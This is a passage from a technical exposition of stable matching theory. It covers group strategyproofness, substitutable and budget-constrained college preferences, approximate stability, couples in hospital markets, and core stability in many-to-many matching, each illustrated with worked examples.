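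Thresholds describe what one student can do while everyone else's reports stay fixed, and Domaniç and colleagues found it hard to extend them to groups. The companion paper instead translates the problem into an imaginary market in which colleges pay students. For such markets, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale had already proved that if the outcome is the best stable one for one side, no group on that side can lie so that every member gains.

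But Demange and Gale had remarked that Gale and Shapley's model is not a special case of theirs. In a market with payments, some payment would always make a person indifferent between two partners, whereas no such amount exists for a student who simply ranks North above South.

The companion paper gets around this by making the price too high for anyone to pay. Each student's ranking determines how much she values a payment from each college. If she ranks one college a tier above another, a payment from the higher one is worth at least λ times as much to her, where λ is very large. For example, if λ is 1,000 and she ranks North one tier above South, South would have to pay her at least 1,000 to match a payment of 1 from North.

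Each seat assigns a value to each student, based mainly on the college's ranking, with a small amount added for the student's priority to break ties. The construction makes λ so large that no seat would ever pay that much. In the stable outcome that is best for the students, every student with a seat receives a payment of at least 1. A college in a lower tier would have to pay at least λ to match this, so she never moves down a tier for a higher payment. Within a tier, payments determine which college she attends.

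Domaniç and colleagues prove that every stable outcome of this imaginary market corresponds to a Pareto-stable assignment. They also show that a student's payoff in the best outcome for the students determines the tier of her college. So if a group of students all reached a better tier by lying, they would all get higher payoffs, which Demange and Gale's theorem rules out.

The best outcomes for the students also correspond to the assignments that the bidding procedure selects. The payments are needed only for the proof, so a clearinghouse never has to calculate them.

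The protection covers only groups in which every member strictly gains. A student might lie to help a friend if doing so left her no worse off, and no stable procedure can always prevent this, even when nobody has ties. The result also assumes that members of the group don't pay one another for their help.

For colleges with several seats, the companion paper states the result only under the minimal extension. Kawase and Sato later proved that it also holds when colleges add up utilities.

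### What the students give up

The assignment isn't always the best stable one for the students. Kawase and Sato give an example with one seat. Ben doesn't care whether he gets it, Ana wants it, and the college ranks Ben above Ana. Ben bids on both the seat and being unassigned, and maximizing total utility gives him the seat. Admitting Ana instead would also be stable, since Ben wouldn't gain by displacing her. Ana would be better off and Ben no worse off, but the college would be worse off.

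Kawase and Sato show that the version in which colleges choose in a fixed order leaves little room to do better for students without giving them reasons to lie. If another procedure is strategyproof for the students, uses the same order of colleges to settle where students go within a tier, and makes some student better off for some reports, then it makes some student worse off for the same or other reports.

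## When responsiveness fails or is not enough

Deferred acceptance works for responsive colleges because they never regret a rejection. A student rejected in favor of better applicants would still be rejected if more people applied. Some colleges whose preferences are not responsive also choose this way, but others don't, including some that value a class by adding up its students' utilities but must pay for the students out of a fixed budget.

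### Substitutable choices

Let Ch(S) be the class a college likes best among those it could form from a set S of applicants. The college's preferences are substitutable if, whenever Ch(S) contains two students s and t, Ch(S ∖ {t}) also contains s. In other words, the college never drops a chosen student because another applicant becomes unavailable. Konishi and Ünver (2003), in *Credible Group-Deviation in Multi-Partner Matching Problems*, credit the condition to Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, who used it in 1982 to study labour markets.

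A responsive college with quota q meets this condition because it chooses its q highest-ranked acceptable applicants. If one of them withdraws, the others are still among the q highest.

A college with a cap on one type of student can meet it too. Suppose North has two seats, ranks Ana, Ben and Cora in that order, and may take only one mathematician. Ana and Ben are mathematicians and Cora is a historian, so North's preferences are

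{Ana, Cora} ▷ {Ben, Cora} ▷ {Ana} ▷ {Ben} ▷ {Cora} ▷ ∅,

with {Ana, Ben} below the empty class. These preferences are not responsive, because North would rather leave a seat empty beside Ana than give it to Ben, whom it finds acceptable. But they are substitutable. From all three applicants, North chooses Ana and Cora. If Ana withdraws, it keeps Cora and adds Ben, and if Cora withdraws, it keeps Ana. Konishi and Ünver give an example of the same form.

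A college that wants a violinist and a cellist for a duo, and neither without the other, does not have substitutable preferences, because it drops the violinist if the cellist withdraws.

When preferences are strict and every college's are substitutable, a stable assignment exists, and deferred acceptance still finds one. In each round, a college now chooses its favourite class from the students it holds and its new applicants. A student and a college form a blocking pair if she prefers the college to her place and the college would choose her from its current class and her. The proof has three steps:

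1. A rejected student stays rejected. If the college chose her from a larger group of applicants, it would still choose her after the extra applicants withdrew one by one, so it would not have rejected her in the first place.
2. Each college's final class is therefore its favourite among all those it could form from everyone who ever applied to it.
3. Any student who prefers a college to her final place has already applied there. The college therefore can't gain by admitting her, or a whole group of such students, whomever it drops to make room.

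Substitutability alone does not guarantee that the procedure is strategyproof for the students. John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom proved that it is strategyproof if colleges also obey the law of aggregate demand, a result recalled in *Approximately Stable Matchings with Budget Constraints* (Kawase and Iwasaki, 2017). Under this law, a college never chooses fewer students when more apply. Responsive colleges obey it, and so does North with its cap. A college that would take Ben and Cora, but would drop both and take only Ana if she also applied, breaks the law even though its choices are substitutable.

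Stable assignments don't require strict preferences either. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019) prove in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* that they exist under a more general form of substitutability that allows ties and incomplete preferences. One example is a firm whose divisions compete for the same hiring budget, so the firm as a whole has no complete ranking of its possible workforces.

### How far the condition can be relaxed

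If even one college's preferences are not substitutable, the other participants can have preferences that leave no stable assignment. This result assumes that preferences are strict, that there is at least one other college, and that a college can block together with several students at once.

Suppose college C chooses both s and t from a set S of applicants, but drops s if t withdraws. Let college D have one seat, prefer s to t and accept nobody else. Student s prefers C to D, and t prefers D to C. The other students in S accept only C, and students outside S accept no college. D then has three possibilities:

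- **D is empty.** Student t likes D best, so t and D block.
- **D has t.** Everyone else in S is either at C or would like to be. C must therefore have its favourite class from S ∖ {t}, or it would block together with the students missing from that class. But this class leaves out s, who then has no place and blocks with D.
- **D has s.** Everyone in S is now either at C or would rather be there, since t can't displace s at D. C therefore blocks together with the students missing from its favourite class, one of whom is s.

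A market with such a college may still be stable, but the converse implies that no weaker condition on each college separately can guarantee stability when the other colleges may have any responsive preferences and the students any strict rankings.

It also depends on allowing groups to block. If C is the college that wants a duo, we can leave C empty and send s to D. Neither musician can form a blocking pair with C, because C wants neither of them alone, and t can't form one with D, because D prefers s. Only C and both musicians together can block this assignment.

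When a student and a college can match on different terms, such as different stipends, conditions weaker than full substitutability can guarantee that a stable matching exists. *Stability and incentives for college admissions with budget constraints* (Abizada, 2016) reviews such conditions. One of them, bilateral substitutes, requires that a new offer never lead a college to accept an offer it had rejected, but it applies only when neither offer's student has another offer before the college. A procedure for assigning cadets to branches of the US Army satisfies one of these weaker conditions but not full substitutability.

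### A budget instead of a quota

College V adds up utilities and has a budget of 2, but no other limit on its class. College W has one seat, ranks b above c and rejects a. Three students apply:

| Student | Cost to V | Value to V | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5 | V only |
| b | 1 | 3 | V, then W |
| c | 1 | 4 | W, then V |

V can afford a alone, or b and c together, or just one of b and c. This allows eleven assignments, and none is stable:

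| V's class | W's class | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | nobody, b or c | V and a |
| {a} | nobody | W and b |
| {a} | {b} | V, b and c |
| {a} | {c} | W and b |
| {b} | nobody | W and c |
| {b} | {c} | V and a |
| {c} | nobody | W and c |
| {c} | {b} | V and a |
| {b,c} | nobody | W and c |

Blocks can form a cycle. Suppose V has b and c, and c leaves for W. V then replaces b, worth 3, with a, worth 5. Student b moves to W and displaces c. Now b and c would both rather be at V, and V prefers the pair, worth 7, to a, so b and c return to V and the cycle starts again.

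V's utilities are additive, but its choices are not substitutable. If all three students apply, V chooses b and c. If c withdraws, V chooses a and rejects b. W corresponds to college D in the proof of the converse, with b as s and c as t.

V ranks a first but leaves her out of its best class because of its budget. With a quota, V's choices would depend only on its ranking of individual students, but with a budget they also depend on how much the students are worth. If b were worth 0.5 instead of 3, V would rank the three students in the same order but prefer a alone to b and c together. The assignment of a to V and b to W would then be stable.

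### Stipends that colleges can adjust

V's costs are fixed, but in Abizada's model a college can divide its budget into stipends as it likes, up to a maximum for each student. The college values money only as a means of attracting students. Colleges have responsive preferences and quotas, and students care about both the college and the stipend.

Abizada proves that a pairwise stable assignment then always exists. Here, one college and one student can block an assignment together, and the college may drop several students to fund her stipend. The proof adapts deferred acceptance by letting each college pay only three amounts: the maximum stipend to as many students as possible, whatever is left over to one more student, and nothing to the rest. A college then never has to drop more than one current student to pay a new one, so the usual argument about rejected applicants still works. This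 approach isn't possible for V, whose costs are fixed, because V has to drop both b and c to admit a.

The procedure is also strategyproof for the students, but it has limits that ordinary deferred acceptance does not. Another pairwise stable assignment may be a Pareto improvement on its result, and Abizada proves that no strategyproof procedure can always avoid this. There may also be no stable assignment that is best for every student. For example, a college with two seats, a budget of 13 and a maximum stipend of 7 can pay one of its two students 7 and the other 6, and each student prefers the assignment in which she gets 7.

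Even with adjustable stipends, groups can still block assignments. Abizada adapts an example by Susan Mongell and Alvin Roth, with two colleges and three students, in which every assignment that no college-student pair can block is blocked by a college and two students together. The underlying choices resemble V's. A college with a budget of 8 may hire one student who asks for 6 and turn down another who asks for 4. If a third student then also asks for 4, the college drops the first and hires the other two, including the one it had turned down.

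### Settling for approximate stability

Kawase and Iwasaki keep additive utilities, fixed wages and blocking by groups, but assume that a hospital reorganises its staff only for a large enough gain. An assignment is α-stable if no hospital can raise its total utility to more than α times its current level by recruiting doctors who would rather work there. Here α represents the cost of switching. In the example, assigning a to V and b to W is 1.4-stable, because the only block would raise V's total from 5 to 7.

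One method changes how hospitals choose in deferred acceptance. A hospital never accepts an offer it has already rejected, even if it later has room, so the procedure works as it would with substitutable choices. But the hospital's staff may not be the best it could afford. If the total value of a hospital's staff is always at least 1/α of the best it could get from everyone who has applied, the final assignment is α-stable, because any doctor who would rather work there has already applied.

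How small α can be depends on the largest share of a hospital's budget that goes to one doctor. If this share is s, Kawase and Iwasaki guarantee a factor of 1/(1 − s), and they prove that no smaller factor can be guaranteed when s is above one-half. For example, if no wage takes more than two-thirds of a budget, the factor is 3. The factor grows without limit as s approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee when one student takes the whole budget, as student a does at V. When a doctor's utility is proportional to the wage, a factor of about 1.62 is always enough.

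The procedures that reach these factors are not strategyproof for the doctors, but Kawase and Iwasaki also give strategyproof versions with weaker guarantees. Even deciding whether an exactly stable assignment exists is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish markets that have one from markets that lack even an α-stable one, for any fixed α above 1.

The approximation to stability can get worse when a college has several budgets, as it might if each student needed money, housing and laboratory space. *Approximately Stable Matchings with General Constraints* (2019) constructs markets with additive utilities in which any achievable α must grow in proportion to the number of separate budgets.

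A clearinghouse could also let colleges overspend a little. *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Budget Constraints* (2017) gives two fast procedures that find a stable assignment if hospitals may exceed their budgets by a bounded amount. One is strategyproof, and the other has the best possible bound. In the example, raising V's budget from 2 to 3 is enough, because V can then admit a and b while W admits c, and all three students get their first choice.

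### Colleges that value a mixed class

A college may also value students differently depending on their classmates. Yiepnou Nana, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Rawlsian Many-to-One Matching with Non-Linear Utility*, study colleges that want both good students and a range of backgrounds. In their simulations, a college ranks a list of acceptable classes, and the utility of the class in position r is

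1/r + λ × (share of pairs of students with different backgrounds),

where λ measures how much the college cares about diversity. A class with only one student gets the full diversity bonus.

They show that such interdependence can rule out a stable assignment. In their example, colleges P and Q have two seats each and find only the following classes acceptable:

- P: {2,5} ▷ {4,5} ▷ {1,4} ▷ {1,2} ▷ {2}
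- Q: {1,2} ▷ {2,3} ▷ {3,5} ▷ {3,4} ▷ {1,3} ▷ {1} ▷ {3}

Students 1 and 2 prefer P, students 3, 4 and 5 prefer Q, and everyone accepts both colleges. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues start from one assignment, carry out one blocking swap after another, and return to where they began after nine swaps. A cycle like this doesn't prove that no stable assignment exists, because a different series of swaps might have ended at one. But their conclusion is correct, as we can check by going through P's possible classes:

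- If P has nobody or {4,5}, student 2 and P block.
- If P has {2}, student 1 and P block.
- If P has {2,5}, student 5 would rather be at Q. If Q has student 3, it gains by making 5 her only classmate. If Q has only student 1, it gains by adding 3, and if it is empty, it gains by admitting 1.
- If P has {1,4}, it would like to replace 1 with 5. Student 5 agrees unless she is at Q, whose class must then be {3,5}. In that case student 2 has no place, and Q gains by replacing 5 with 2.
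- If P has {1,2}, it would also like to replace 1 with 5. If 5 is at Q, then student 4 has no place, and P gains by replacing 2 with 4.

P accepts 4 and 5 together but neither alone, so its preferences are not substitutable. Non-linearity by itself does not prevent a stable assignment. One always exists under the responsive preferences with six applicants and two seats, even though no sum can reproduce them, and one always exists under a cap on mathematicians. V's utilities, by contrast, are linear.

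Since stability may be impossible, Yiepnou Nana and colleagues propose making the worst-off college as well off as possible. They look for the assignment μ that maximises the smallest value of U_c(μ(c)) over all colleges c. They call this aim Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

One algorithm starts with deferred acceptance and then tries to help the worst-off college by adding or swapping single students without making another college worse off. The other considers randomly selected students. In simulations with 500 students and 10 colleges, both raised the lowest utility further than a simple method without swaps, and the random version did best. Neither algorithm is certain to find the best assignment.

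The objective leaves out the students' preferences. If we ignore the diversity bonus in the example with P and Q, the highest possible minimum is one-half. Giving {4,5} to P and {1,2} to Q achieves it, but then all four admitted students get their second choice. Student 2 and P would also both gain by breaking the assignment. The objective also compares utilities between colleges, which requires a common scale.

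### Couples

Responsive colleges may not be enough if students' preferences depend on one another. Two doctors who live together, for example, may care about both jobs. A couple's preferences are responsive if the couple is better off whenever one partner moves to a job he or she prefers and the other's job stays the same.

*Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Couples having Responsive Preferences* (Khare, Roy and Storcken, 2025) shows that a stable assignment may not exist even if all hospitals and couples are responsive. Its smaller example has one hospital with two posts and four doctors, whom the hospital ranks from 1 to 4. The hospital prefers any two doctors to one and prefers {1,4} to {2,3}. Doctors 2 and 3 are single and want to work there.

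Doctors 1 and 4 are a couple. Doctor 1 would rather be unemployed than work at this hospital, while doctor 4 wants the job. From best to worst, the couple ranks the outcomes as follows: only 4 works there, both do, neither does, only 1 does. These preferences are responsive. But no assignment is stable:

- If doctor 1 works at the hospital, the couple gains if doctor 1 leaves.
- If only doctor 4 of the couple works there, at least one of doctors 2 and 3 has no job. The hospital gains by hiring that doctor, in place of 4 if necessary.
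- If neither partner works there, the hospital hires 2 and 3 to fill its posts. It then gains by replacing them with 1 and 4, and the couple gains too.

Whether a stable assignment exists here depends on how the hospital compares the pair of its 1st and 4th choices with the pair of its 2nd and 3rd. If it preferred {2,3}, hiring those two doctors would be stable. Without couples, the existence of a stable assignment would never depend on this comparison.

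In a second example, with three hospitals and six doctors, no stable assignment exists even though both partners prefer any hospital to unemployment, so unwillingness to work is not the cause.

Khare and colleagues then ask which preferences prevent the problem. They give one condition for couples and one for hospitals:

- **Extreme altruism** restricts couples. Suppose one partner prefers some other place to hospital h, where a place may mean unemployment. The couple must then prefer that this partner goes there, rather than that both work at h. This must hold wherever the other partner ends up, as long as that place is no worse for the other partner than unemployment and the first partner likes it no better than his or her own. The condition applies only if h has at least two fewer posts than there are doctors in the market.
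- **Aversion to couple diversity** restricts hospitals. If two doctors rank between the partners of a couple, the hospital must prefer those two doctors to the couple. The condition applies only if both partners are acceptable and more doctors rank above the weaker partner than the hospital has posts.

A stable assignment exists for all responsive hospital preferences if and only if the couples satisfy the first condition. Likewise, one exists for all responsive couple preferences if and only if the hospitals satisfy the second condition. But if every doctor prefers any job to unemployment, the second condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

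Both proofs use ordinary deferred acceptance, with partners applying separately. Only a couple moving together to a single hospital could then block the resulting matching. In such a move, one partner gives up a better place so that the other can have a job the hospital would not have offered to that partner alone. The couple refuses this exchange under extreme altruism, and the hospital refuses it under aversion to couple diversity.

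Extreme altruism is very demanding because it requires two partners to rank all the hospitals they both find acceptable in the same order. In the example, the couple would have to prefer both being unemployed to both working at the hospital.

Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn had earlier proved, in *Stable Matchings and Preferences of Couples*, that stable assignments exist if couples' preferences are responsive or satisfy a slightly weaker condition. The two results define blocking differently. For Klaus and Klijn, a couple can block an assignment only if each partner individually displaces a lower-ranked doctor. Doctor 4 can't displace 2 or 3, so hiring 2 and 3 is stable by their definition. Khare and colleagues let the hospital compare the couple as a whole with the two doctors the couple would replace.

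Their definition treats couples as a unit only when they arrive. A hospital that dismisses one partner doesn't consider that the other may leave too. Khare and colleagues defend this as realistic, because the hospital would otherwise have to predict where the dismissed doctor will go and whether the couple will want to stay together.

Klaus and Klijn also proved that if couples dislike unemployment in a certain limited sense, no class of couples' preferences larger than the one they studied guarantees stability. Even small departures from responsiveness, such as a wish to work closer together, can leave a market with no stable assignment. Khare and Roy study such couples in markets where all hospitals rank individual doctors identically, and characterise the couples' preferences that still allow stability.

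Small changes in the number of posts can restore stability. *Couples can be tractable* (Csáji, Manlove and colleagues, 2023) gives a fast algorithm for a class of couples that gain whenever one partner moves to a better hospital. The algorithm finds a stable assignment after changing each hospital's number of posts by at most one. In the example with four doctors, adding or removing one post restores stability. With three posts, the hospital can hire doctors 2, 3 and 4, which gives the couple its favourite outcome. With one post, it can hire doctor 2.

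Couples are also less likely to prevent stability when they are rare. *Stability in large matching markets with complementarities* finds that, in large markets with random preferences, a stable assignment exists with high probability if the number of couples grows more slowly than the market. If couples remain a fixed share of the market, the chance that no stable assignment exists does not shrink to zero as the market grows.

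### Group deviations when students hold several places

A student who can attend several colleges resembles a college with several seats. Roth proved in 1984 that an assignment without blocking pairs still exists if both sides have substitutable preferences. But larger groups of students and colleges may now be able to block it.

Biró and Csáji (2024), in *Strong core and Pareto-optimality in the multiple partners matching problem*, give an example with four participants on each side. In terms of students and colleges, everyone has room for two partners and the following ranking:

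| Student | Ranking | College | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x, z, w, y | x | b, c, d, a |
| b | y, z, w, x | y | a, c, d, b |
| c | x, y | z | a, b |
| d | x, y | w | a, b |

The only assignment without blocking pairs matches students a and b with colleges z and w, and students c and d with colleges x and y. In it, a, b, x and y each get their 2nd and 3rd choices. If these four matched only with one another, each would get their 1st and 4th choices instead, which all four prefer if their preferences are lexicographic.

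No pair could start this exchange. Student a wants x, but x ranks her last and will take her only if it also gets b. Student b ranks x last and will accept it only if he also gets y. When each student takes only one place, no student can accept a worse college in order to get a better one as well, so any group that can upset an assignment contains a blocking pair.

Whether a larger group can gain depends on how its members compare pairs of partners. If any of the four preferred the pair of its 2nd and 3rd choices, this group would not form.

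Konishi and Ünver studied the problem because of British markets for newly qualified doctors, who each had to complete one medical and one surgical post. Different regions used different matching procedures. Every procedure that a region later abandoned had produced assignments with blocking pairs, and the replacements did not. Konishi and Ünver wanted to explain why the replacements lasted, since larger groups might have upset them too.

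Konishi and Ünver answer that many group agreements would not hold. Suppose a, b, x and y agree to the exchange. Student a could take her place at x but keep her old place at z instead of accepting y, her last choice. College y would then have no reason to take part. Konishi and Ünver call a group's plan executable only if no member or pair of members would gain by departing from it in this way while outsiders stay passive. An assignment is credibly group-stable if no group has an executable plan that makes its members better off.

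*Credible group stability in many-to-many matching problems* (2005), like its earlier version, proves that the credibly group-stable assignments are exactly those without blocking pairs if one side has responsive preferences and the other has categorywise-responsive ones. Categorywise responsiveness fits the British doctors. A doctor's preferences are responsive among medical posts and among surgical posts, with a separate quota for each, and her comparison of medical posts doesn't depend on which surgical post she has. If both sides have categorywise-responsive preferences, a credibly group-stable assignment may not exist.

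If groups can make binding agreements, there may be no safe assignment. Biró and Csáji prove that the core defined by weak domination, which they call the strong core, can be empty. In their example of twelve participants with lexicographic preferences, smaller groups upset every assignment but one. In the remaining assignment, four participants each have their 3rd and 4th choices, and they can trade these among themselves for their 2nd and 5th. But that exchange leaves out others whom the four rank first, and who can then break it up. Deciding whether a market has a non-empty strong core is NP-hard, even if nobody has room for more than two partners.

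Lexicographic preferences are both additive and responsive, so neither additivity nor responsiveness rules out these failures, or the failure of Pareto-stability described earlier in the market with five participants on each side.

The opposite kind of preference does prevent them. Suppose everyone on both sides cares first about how many partners they have, then about their worst partner, using the next worst to break ties. Biró and Csáji call these preferences reverse-lexicographic and prove that every assignment without blocking pairs is then in the strong core, and therefore Pareto-optimal. In the example with four students and four colleges, a, b, x and y would keep their 2nd and 3rd choices, because the exchange would give each a 4th choice.
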